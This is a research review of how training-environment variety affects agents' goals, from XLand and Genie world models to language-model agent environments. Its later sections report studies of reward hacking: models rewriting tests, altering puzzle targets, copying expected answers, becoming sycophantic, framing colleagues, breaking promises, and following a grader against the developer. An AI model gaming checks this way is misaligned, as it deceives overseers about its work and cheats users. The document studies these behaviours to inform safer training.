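*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The paper's agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times. The world resets after each attempt, which lasts 10 to 40 seconds, but AdA keeps its memory. AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which the earlier XLand agents did not.

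On 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution, AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80%. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag. The researchers then varied the training:

| Change in training | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Task pool increased from 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, especially on the tasks AdA found hardest and with a larger network |
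| Memory increased from 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially with more attempts |
| Maximum attempts per task increased from 6 to 24, with a longer memory | Improvement continued for over 30 minutes instead of stopping by the 13th attempt |
| Longer memory, but still at most 6 attempts | No benefit |
| Tasks chosen by a filter or by estimated regret, instead of uniformly | Much higher scores, with regret working best |

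Each comparison used a single random seed because results varied little between seeds. A simpler network with internal memory but no attention mechanism for looking back at specific past moments failed to adapt.

The larger task pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and the smaller one 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. Each description could appear with more layouts in the larger pool, so an agent should find it harder to keep misreading one. The higher scores don't show that this happened, because better skills would also raise scores on test tasks drawn from the training distribution.

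Choosing tasks by regret should protect against proxy goals better than the original XLand filter, but as in the maze games, this depends on how well the program estimates regret.

AdA might also notice a misreading by seeing its reward. If it goes to the top floor and earns nothing, it can try something else on the next attempt. But the descriptions were always accurate in training, so AdA may have learned to treat missing reward as a sign of a hidden rule.

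AdA's clearest failure was a task that required using one object as a tool to move another. People could do this, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even 25 billion tasks can provide little practice at something people find easy.

### Worlds generated from a prompt

XLand's designers had to program every tile, object and rule. An interactive world model learns to imitate environments from data instead. It is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next image:

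$$x_{t+1}\sim p(x\mid \text{prompt},\,\text{recent images},\,a_t)$$

where a_t is the latest action of the user or agent. The prompt describes the starting scene, and each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which Google DeepMind (2025) released as a research preview, produces 24 images per second and takes into account up to a minute of what came before. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*, it needs no explicit 3D model of the scene, so the world stays consistent only as long as the predictions do.

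Accounts of how long that is have varied:

| Model | Announced | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Up to 60 seconds, though worlds typically degraded after 20 |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | "Multiple minutes" at launch, but about one minute in a 2026 talk by Google |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Up to two minutes |

The lower figure for Genie 2 comes from *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an interview with one of Genie's developers, and the higher one from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024). TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* describes the 2026 talk, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* gives the figure for Genie 4. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, Genie 3 sessions can last up to three minutes. A longer session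 doesn't guarantee that the scene stays the same, however. Two minutes is as long as one XLand episode and much shorter than the half-hour over which AdA kept improving.

### SIMA in generated worlds

Google DeepMind has tested its SIMA agents, which follow instructions in 3D games, in several of these models. SIMA could solve simple tasks in Genie 2's worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a later agent that can also hold conversations and reason through complex tasks. This agent completed tasks in games it had not seen and in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, and it improved in new environments by learning from its own experience.

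This is evidence that SIMA 2's skills transfer to unfamiliar scenery. But a success rate alone can't show whether an agent that finds a red door in a generated street was looking for the door or for the place where doors usually are. Failures would also need careful interpretation. SIMA 2 has a relatively short memory so that it can respond quickly, and it might abandon a task because it has lost track of what it saw earlier.

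Success is also harder to judge than in XLand, where a program checks the positions of the objects. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says that researchers set SIMA's goals and that Genie 3 isn't given them. A person or another model therefore has to judge success from the images. If a model does this and accepts any door-like object in the usual place, the agent can earn reward for pursuing the proxy. Generating more worlds won't correct this, because the fault is in the reward.

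Training agents in generated worlds is still at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a possible "limitless curriculum of novel worlds" for future agents. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that the company still describes training agents like SIMA as a possible use of Genie 4's worlds. In one robotics experiment, a language model broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

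### Correlations learned from video

A world model can produce endless variety and still preserve the correlation between the intended goal and its proxy. Engadget reports that Genie 2 learned from a large video dataset, but Google DeepMind gave no further details about it. If most kitchens in such videos have a sink under a window, the prompt "a kitchen" will probably produce a sink under a window too. The cupboards might differ in style in every world while the distinguishing share for "go to the window" stayed close to zero.

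In XLand, a designer can read the generator's code to see what it keeps constant. A world model has no explicit rules to read, so its correlations are harder to find. They may also be closer to those of the real world, which helps with teaching skills but helps less with separating the sink from the window.

A designer can use prompts to request a sink on the wall opposite the window, or to change a world while the agent is in it. Google DeepMind describes such changes in Genie 3 as a way to create "what if" situations for agents, and Genie 4 lets users add people and objects mid-session. Prompting could be a much easier way than rewriting a game to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

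However, the model has to preserve the unusual arrangement, and details in Genie 4 can still drift in longer simulations. If the agent turns away from the sink, the model might redraw it in the usual place, under the window. This is conjecture, but the error would be particularly awkward because the level would no longer distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

The prompts could create another correlation. If a language model writes both the world and the goal, it may always put the requested object somewhere prominent. The agent could then learn to approach whatever is most prominent. Generating worlds before choosing goals, or pairing worlds and goals at random as XLand does, would reduce this risk.

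### Randomizing a learned simulator

Learned simulators usually have no settings for friction or texture that a designer could randomize, but Wellmer and Kwok (2021) found a way to vary such a simulator in *Dropout's Dream Land*. They trained a network on recordings of a game to predict what would happen next, including the reward and whether the episode would end. They then trained an agent entirely on these predictions and tested it in the original game.

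Dropout created variety by temporarily switching off randomly chosen parts of a network. Each choice of parts gives slightly different predictions and so acts as a different simulator, and the choice changed at every step. In a car-racing game, 64 candidate agents each played 16 episodes of up to 1,000 steps in every round of training, so a round could include about a million simulators.

The simulator also needs dropout during training. Otherwise, switching off parts of it later can change the task itself. Averaging the simulator's predictions wouldn't work, because the agent would train in a single average environment. Wellmer and Kwok report that their method transferred to the original games better than earlier methods did.

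The method addresses errors in the simulator but probably does little about proxy goals, because all the simulators learn from the same recordings. If every recording of CoinRun shows the coin at the end of the level, the simulators will all tend to put it there.

The predicted reward adds a further problem. The network learns it by minimizing

$$(r-\hat r)^2$$

where r is the recorded reward and r̂ the prediction. If the coin is always beside the end wall, a network that predicts reward for reaching the wall fits the recordings as well as one that predicts reward for touching the coin. An agent could then earn predicted reward at the wall even in a simulated level with no coin there. Randomizing the coin's position inside the simulator would not help unless the reward prediction followed the coin.

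### How to test whether a goal is general

Giving the agent its goal as an input makes a more precise test possible. To find out whether an agent reads "purple pyramid" as "top floor", a researcher could build three versions of the same world:

1. The pyramid is on the top floor, as in training.
2. The pyramid is on the ground floor, and there is no top floor.
3. The pyramid is on the ground floor, and the agent can also reach the top floor.

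The researcher would record how often the agent reaches the pyramid and how often it goes to the top floor instead. An agent that finds the pyramid in the first two versions but goes to the top floor in the third has probably learned the proxy. One that wanders or gets stuck in the third has more likely lost its skill.

As a control, the researcher can put a yellow cube where the pyramid was in the third version and ask for the cube. If the agent fetches the cube but didn't fetch the pyramid from the same spot, poor navigation can't explain the failure. The agent might still be unable to recognize the pyramid, so the researcher should also check that it can pick out the pyramid from other objects on the top floor. This test won't work on a CoinRun agent, because researchers can't ask it for a different object.

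XLand's generator could produce all of these worlds, and its program could score them exactly. But the published tests mostly measured how much reward agents earned in new games. In Genie, a researcher would have to prompt for the worlds, check that they stayed as requested, and have someone who doesn't know the expected outcome judge the results.

Before training in generated worlds, a designer can also estimate how often a cue and the goal come apart. The simplest way is to generate many worlds from the intended prompts and count the exceptions. If the sink is under the window in all of 300 independently generated kitchens, the designer can be about 95% confident that the distinguishing share is below 1%, since

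$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

In two of the three maze games, agents needed around 10% of cases to be exceptions to learn the intended goal. A designer who found no exceptions in 300 kitchens would therefore have good reason to request some with the sink in a different place.

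## Training environments for language model agents

Language model agents also train in generated environments, but these consist of text and software instead of rooms and mazes. An agent might work in a simulated online shop, a folder of documents or a coding exercise. Researchers now train some models in hundreds of such environments, mainly so that the models can handle kinds of tasks they haven't seen before.

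### The parts of an environment

Suppose an agent works for an online shop, and a customer wants an order sent to a new address. The environment has five parts:

- The task text gives the agent the customer's request and the shop's rules.
- The tools are the operations that the agent can call, such as looking up an order or changing an address.
- A stateful program holds the shop's data, carries out each tool call and remembers the changes.
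- The harness is the software that runs the model. It shows the model its instructions and the results of its tool calls, passes on its next call, and decides how much of a long history to keep.
- The checker works out the reward, often from the shop's data at the end of the episode.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training environments for language model agents using the same states, actions, observations and rewards as any other reinforcement learning problem, except that the actions are mostly text. A task and its starting data make up a level, and one environment can supply many levels.

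Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, had language models write almost everything except the harness:

1. A model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what software each task would need.
2. It plans the data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python program.
3. A second model calls the tools, sometimes with deliberately bad requests, while a third reads the code and judges whether each call worked properly. After 100 rounds, the researchers discard any program that passed fewer than 85% of them.
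4. A model invents starting data, a difficult task that suits the data, and a checklist of what should be true at the end. It turns each item on the checklist into a small function.

If there are K functions f₁ to f_K, and S is the final state of the data, the reward is the fraction of functions that return "true":

$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[f_k(S)=\text{true}\big]$$

An agent that satisfies three of four items earns 0.75, whatever steps it took. Earlier methods often compared the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, which penalized valid alternative sequences.

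Randomization depends on correct rewards, but the evidence that these rewards are correct is limited. An environment could pass with up to 15% of its tool calls judged faulty. Song and colleagues tested the checking functions mainly by confirming that stronger models earned higher scores. That test could miss a function that rewards the wrong outcome if stronger models are also better at producing that outcome.

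### From a few domains to hundreds of environments

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes most public environments for agents, including those released in 2023 and 2024, as narrow, with each covering particular websites, platforms or workflows. The larger collections came later. For *RLVE* (2026), which first appeared in November 2025, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues built 400 environments by hand. They had tried using language models, but struggled to get unambiguous questions, reliable problem generators, and checkers that could handle unusual answers. EnvScaler's automated method produced 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks, for roughly $1 per environment and 6 cents per task.

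These counts are hard to compare. In RLVE, "sort these numbers" is one environment, while in EnvScaler an environment is a whole service, with 19 tools on average. A collection can also have many tasks but little variety in its surroundings, so the number of environments is not very informative unless we know how they differ.

### One environment or 256

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the number of environments matters when the supply of problems is unlimited. Each of their environments is a program that generates one kind of problem, such as completing a Sudoku grid, and scores the answer. The model answers in a single turn and can't run code, so it has to solve even a problem like sorting a list by reasoning.

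The checkers rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. To set an integration problem, for example, the program generates a function and gives the model its derivative to integrate. It then differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the original derivative, so it never has to integrate anything.

Like CoinRun, these generators have fixed rules. In one, the task is to find a path that visits every point in a network exactly once. The generator builds each network around such a path, so a model trained on it never encounters a network without one.

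Each environment starts with its easiest problems and adds a harder level whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the hardest current level. In training on 256 environments, this worked better than drawing problems from a fixed range of difficulties.

The main comparison used collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication, and the collection of four added division, sorting and a number game. Four models were trained on each collection, then tested on 2,500 problems from 50 environments left out of training. Larger collections gave better results for all four models. Multiplication can supply endless new problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

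A larger collection is also more likely to include something close to a test environment. For instance, the 50 held-out environments include a skyscraper logic puzzle, and the collection of 256 includes a variant of it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on problems similar to the test problems and not from variety in general. Training on one environment might also have given a different result if that environment had been richer than multiplication.

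Zeng and colleagues then took a small model that had stopped improving on a dataset of about 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the score by 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the computing power. This comparison is good evidence that the new environments were useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their number, because the problems and the control of difficulty changed too.

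### Which problems the training method discards

RLVE's training method could affect proxy goals, although Zeng and colleagues did not study them. The model answers each problem 16 times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, none scores above the average, and the program discards the problem.

Suppose a model pursues a proxy goal, and the reward is all or nothing. In a distinguishing problem, the model achieves the intended goal by accident with probability p. The chance that at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds is

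$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

When p is 1%, this is only 15%, so training would discard about 85% of the distinguishing problems, the ones that could correct the model. When p is 10%, training would keep about 81% of them.

RLVE's rule for raising difficulty is less of a concern because RLVE never lowers the difficulty, unlike DORAEMON, the method used for the box-pushing robot. If problems that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one first appear at a certain level, a model that keeps failing them will stay at that level and keep receiving them.

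### Four kinds of programming problem

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of problems fixed and spread them over more environments. A language model wrote the problems, which were of four kinds:

- Write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs.
- Given a program and its output, find an input that produces it.
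- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Find an input that makes a program fail a test.

One group of models trained on 20,000 problems of the first kind, and another on 5,000 of each kind. The mixed group did better on two mathematics benchmarks, even though all the training problems were about code. On coding benchmarks, it did slightly worse with one attempt per problem and better with ten.

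Training on the mixture also led to better results on the mathematics benchmarks than training on 25,000 real programming contest problems, for both Qwen and Llama models. Adding more real problems helped much less, and performance levelled off early with either 25,000 or 81,000 of them.

The size of these benefits is uncertain because Sancaktar et al. and Zeng et al. show the effect of adding environments as training curves, without stating the final differences in numbers.

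The comparison with 20,000 problems of a single kind is better evidence that variety helps than the comparison with real problems, which also differed in source and difficulty. But one of the added kinds may just be good practice for mathematics. Predicting a program's output, for example, means carrying out a calculation step by step. Training separate models on 20,000 problems of each kind would show whether the mixture itself matters.

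### Realism, detail and long plans

Liu and colleagues asked which single training environment least harms a model's abilities elsewhere. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. ALFWorld simulates household chores, WebShop simulates an online shop, SciWorld simulates a laboratory, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target.

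The table shows success rates in the environments the model did not train in. The second column gives the average length of what the agent sees at each step in the training environment, and the third gives the average number of steps it takes there. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, the maximum.

| Trained in | Characters seen | Steps | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
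| Starting model | – | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

Training in any one environment made the model worse in the others, so the experiment measures how much ability the model keeps rather than how much it transfers. Training in Sokoban or SciWorld did the least damage, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how much information the agent has to process and how far ahead it has to plan. Realism seemed to matter less. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more than Sokoban does, yet a model trained in Sokoban did better in SciWorld than one trained in ALFWorld.

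Four environments are too few to establish this. Many other properties could put them in the same order, and the difference in steps between ALFWorld and SciWorld is small. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

The researchers directly tested one of the two explanations, that practice at ignoring clutter is useful, by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in about half of its training episodes, such as a remark that the wall is blue. Average success in the other environments rose by 1.2 percentage points after training in ALFWorld, 4.4 after WebShop and 1.3 after Sokoban, which supports that explanation. But adding text is observation augmentation, so it doesn't add levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

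Training before reinforcement learning also affected the results. The starting model in the table had learned to copy example transcripts from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. After training in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of a similar model trained without the examples fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But the examples seem to have made Sokoban skills easier to lose. Training in WebShop cut the first model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the score of the model without the examples stayed at about 12.5%.

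EnvScaler provides further evidence that training environments don't have to resemble the test. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by similarity to those in a tool-use benchmark, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both improved by about the same amount. In another test, most of the benefit came from the first 20 environments, with slower gains after that. In both experiments, though, the models learned by copying a stronger model's transcripts, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

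The full EnvScaler method, copying followed by reinforcement learning, raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the same benchmark from 28.9% to 41.9%. Reinforcement learning contributed 4.9 of those 13 points.

### Changing the harness

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, left the tasks alone and varied the harness. They divided it into five parts: the instructions, the format of the tools, the format of the results, the handling of long histories, and the procedure the agent has to follow. Three versions of each part give

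$$3^5=243$$

possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appears exactly twice. Drawing harnesses at random would take about 78 to have a 99% chance of including every pair.

The table gives one model's average scores on a benchmark of general office and file tasks. Claude Code is a commercial harness that neither version of the model had trained with.

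| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness lost nearly 12 points when the harness changed, while the other lost only 1. The first model had evidently learned to rely on details of its harness. Across three benchmarks, two model sizes and two training algorithms, the average gain on unseen harnesses ranged from 3.57 to 9.80 points.

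Training on all 243 harnesses worked less well than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the ones used for testing. This is probably because the total amount of training was fixed, so each harness got about 20 turns when there were 243 and about 270 when there were 18. The choice of harnesses also mattered. A smaller model scored 47.9 on unseen harnesses after training on 18 random ones, and 52.8 after training on the balanced set.

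Changing the harness breaks cues that belong to the harness, such as a tool's name, but not misleading patterns in the tasks themselves.

### Success in a new domain and the agent's goal

None of these experiments puts an intended goal in conflict with a proxy. They measure only how often a model succeeds at new tasks.

Suppose customers in every simulated shop only ask about their latest order. An agent that changes the order the customer describes will earn the same reward as one that always changes the latest order. As with the coin in CoinRun, adding more shops with the same pattern would not distinguish the two agents in training or testing.

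A drop in score is also ambiguous. The model that got worse at Sokoban after training in WebShop may have lost some skill at planning moves, or it may have pursued a goal that had worked in WebShop.

A better test would be fairly easy to build, because the checker can inspect all of the shop's data. Researchers could give each customer several orders and have the customer ask to change the address on an older one. They would write one set of checking functions for that order and another, used only for measurement, for the latest order. An agent that correctly updates the address on the latest order instead can still use the tools but is pursuing the wrong goal, while one that updates neither has more likely lost the ability to use them. Repeating the test on models trained in 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments would show whether adding environments changes what the models pursue.

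## Cues shared by many language model training environments

Training in more environments helps language model agents handle unfamiliar ones, but it can't remove a cue that all the environments share. Some shared cues are superficial, such as a label that appears on every question of one kind. The automatic checker is harder to deal with, because passing its checks earns reward in every environment.

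### A tag that triggered web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied superficial cues under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned reward for a correct final answer. In one training run, every factual question began with a tag giving its source as "WEB_INDEX_742", and no mathematics question did. The tag did not state whether a question needed a search.

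They then gave the trained model each test question twice, with and without the tag, and measured

$$\Delta=P(\text{search}\mid\text{question with tag})-P(\text{search}\mid\text{same question without tag})$$

Searching the web doesn't help with the mathematics questions, so a positive Δ there means the tag causes needless searches. On GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, the model searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it, a rise of 39.2 percentage points. On DeepMath, the harder set that supplied the training questions, the rise was 19.9 points. Before training, the tag made almost no difference.

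Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a designer who looked only at the answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches.

Another cue was an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. Yang and colleagues varied how closely it was tied to factual questions by adding it to some mathematics questions too:

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Rise in needless searches, DeepMath (points) | Rise in needless searches, GSM8K (points) |
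|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

At the 80% setting, one in five cued questions was a mathematics question, a larger share of exceptions than agents needed in the maze games. That share was probably still too small here, because a model that searches needlessly can ignore the results and answer correctly, so it loses little or no reward.

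The sudden drop between 80% and 70% may not be a real threshold. Each setting had only one training run, with one random seed, and each run lasted only 30 steps, or about two passes through the 1,000 questions.

The shortcut formed only for the tool that the model had learned to use. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the mathematics questions instead, the model did not learn to run needless Python code on factual ones. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as code-like cues attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Two tools are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a weak model could pass a test for shortcuts that a more capable one would fail.

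Yang and colleagues removed the effect by changing the reward. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. Needless searches fell almost to zero, and the model maintained its accuracy on the mathematics questions. If the training questions were unchanged, none of the mathematics questions had the tag, so the penalty probably worked by teaching the model not to search on any mathematics question. The reported results for the penalty cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

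### The checker as a shared cue

A designer who knows about a tag can put it on other questions, but can't separate the checker from the reward in this way. If a coding agent earns reward whenever its program passes the tests, that feedback fits both "write the program the user asked for" and "make the tests pass", and adding thousands of similar coding tasks doesn't distinguish between the two goals.

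More generally, let V_e(π) be the average score that the checker in environment e gives to a policy π, and let w_e be that environment's share of training. Compare π_task, which does the task, with π_check, which does whatever scores highest:

$$\sum_e w_e\big[V_e(\pi_{\text{check}})-V_e(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]\ge 0$$

By definition, no policy scores higher than π_check in any environment, so every term is zero or positive. Adding environments adds more such terms, but none of the new environments can be a distinguishing level that penalizes π_check.

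Whether the terms are positive or zero depends on the checker:

- **A faulty checker** rewards something other than the task. For example, it might accept a program after the agent has edited the tests. The terms are then positive, and training favours satisfying the checker over doing the task. This is reward misspecification.
- **A sound checker** gives full marks only for doing the task. The terms are zero, so the reward doesn't favour either policy. They may come apart later, when nobody is checking or when the agent can reach the test file. This tie is what makes goal misgeneralization possible.

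Repairing a faulty checker therefore removes the incentive to cheat, but the intended goal and the proxy still earn the same reward. The needless web searches had a similar cause. The checker scored the answers correctly but gave almost the same reward whether the model searched because of the question or because of the tag.

### Reward hacking that carries over to new tasks

Most of the evidence concerns faulty checkers, which models can exploit to earn reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and several teams have tested whether models that learn it in one environment also do it in others.

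In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which they could measure exactly how often a model earns reward without solving the puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can edit both files, it can earn reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, which the researchers kept out of training, shows whether the model solved the puzzle.

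Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning in which models learned to copy about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 190 (1.2%) of which were hacks. After both steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples, its hacking stayed near zero. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make agents pursue it much more reliably. Here, an even smaller share of bad examples had a large effect in the opposite direction.

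The hacking carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests visible to the model, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a version of Qwen specialized in coding. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the test in the puzzle environment, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition rather than one trick. Part of the rise could instead come from the models getting worse at honest programming, because the measure counts only solutions that passed. Fewer honest passes would raise the share that cheated even if the number of cheats did not increase.

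A cleaner test uses tasks in which the goals conflict. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could hack. They then evaluated it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions fails. Hacking rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on another. Every training environment was hackable, a harsher condition than a realistic mixture. They suggest that rewarding such behavior could be one factor behind recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew about.

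Hacking can also spread beyond code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The wider effects are less consistent. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's production training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and found consistent hacking but inconsistent misbehavior. In one setting, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of tests after one training run and 39%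 after another, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 25% and 15%. Both framed colleagues significantly more often than models trained the same way with the hacks disabled. OpenAI's two open models never learned to hack in that setting. This kind of spread differs from hacking on a new task because framing a colleague doesn't satisfy a checker.

### Varied faults, harnesses and safety training

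Variety among faulty checkers doesn't protect against hacking and may make it more general. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to hack, gpt-oss-20b used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. When asked, both used them in about 35%, so the Qwen model could find the exploits but seldom used them unless asked.

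That result came from copying examples, and reinforcement learning might have changed it. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a smaller Qwen 3 model cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions after copying examples, but in 17% after reinforcement learning. But EleutherAI found that reinforcement learning alone was very slow to teach Qwen 3 models to hack.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* provides further evidence that variety can make things worse. Training a model to exploit faults in three areas (coding tests, sycophancy and a preference for long answers) had stronger effects than training it in any one of them.

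Varying the harness is unlikely to stop a model from exploiting the checker, because a model could learn to edit test files in all 18 of the training harnesses used by Bai and colleagues. Their study measured success rather than hacking.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether safety training reduces hacking. Before putting models in the hacking environments, they trained them to follow a written constitution that included the rule "never game an evaluation", but the models still learned to hack coding tasks. The researchers then devoted roughly a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution and rewarded the models for following it, but hacking on the coding tasks did not fall.

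The constitution did reduce hacking on text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note graded by its number of grateful phrases. On these tasks, the models hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same hacking training. These tasks are more like the constitution questions, since both involve a single written reply. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that safety training might work better in environments where the model takes many steps.

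### What corrected checkers can do

A designer could vary the checkers so that they don't all share the same faults. One could use hidden tests, another could compare files before and after the agent's work, and a third could reward the agent for reporting that the tests contradict the instructions. An agent that pursued "edit the tests" or "copy the visible answers" would then lose reward in some environments, so those environments would be distinguishing levels for these narrower proxy goals.

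There is some evidence that this works. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 1 − p. Hacking in the puzzle environment fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter of two such instructions reduced the share of puzzles it solved to zero. The penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased, though this was still well above the 3% before any of this training.

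A simple calculation shows when penalties should work. If the checker detects a fraction d of hacks and the model solves the task honestly with probability s, hacking earns more on average whenever

$$1-dp>s$$

In the puzzle environment, comparing the files catches every hack, so d is 1. With the largest penalty, 0.75, a hack earns a reward of 0.25, which is still more than an honest attempt earns on average on puzzles the model would solve less than a quarter of the time. If the checker caught only half of the hacks, honest attempts would earn more on average only if the model solved more than 62.5% of puzzles.

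A model can also learn which hacks go undetected. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes six toy environments in which penalizing detectable hacks failed to suppress undetectable ones. The researchers tuned the environments to produce this outcome, so the results show that it can happen but not how often.

Correcting the checker in one area may also do little to reduce gaming in another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a countermeasure trained on sycophancy reduced gaming of coding tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

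### Models that try to work out what is rewarded

A more general proxy goal is to work out what the current grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because it depends on the model's beliefs about its grader. A reward-seeking model may do its work honestly as long as it believes the grader rewards honesty. A model that always skips difficult tests is reward hacking, even though it may have no such beliefs.

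To measure reward-seeking, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python and the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=P(\text{compact}\mid\text{grader prefers compact})-P(\text{compact}\mid\text{developer prefers compact})$$

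A large positive gap means the model follows the grader even against the developer's wishes. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to hack served as a check on the method. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

They then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. Later versions were therefore becoming more responsive to the grader's preferences in particular, not just to any preference in the documents. The change also affected honesty in a test where the model promises not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in a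 late version than in an early one.

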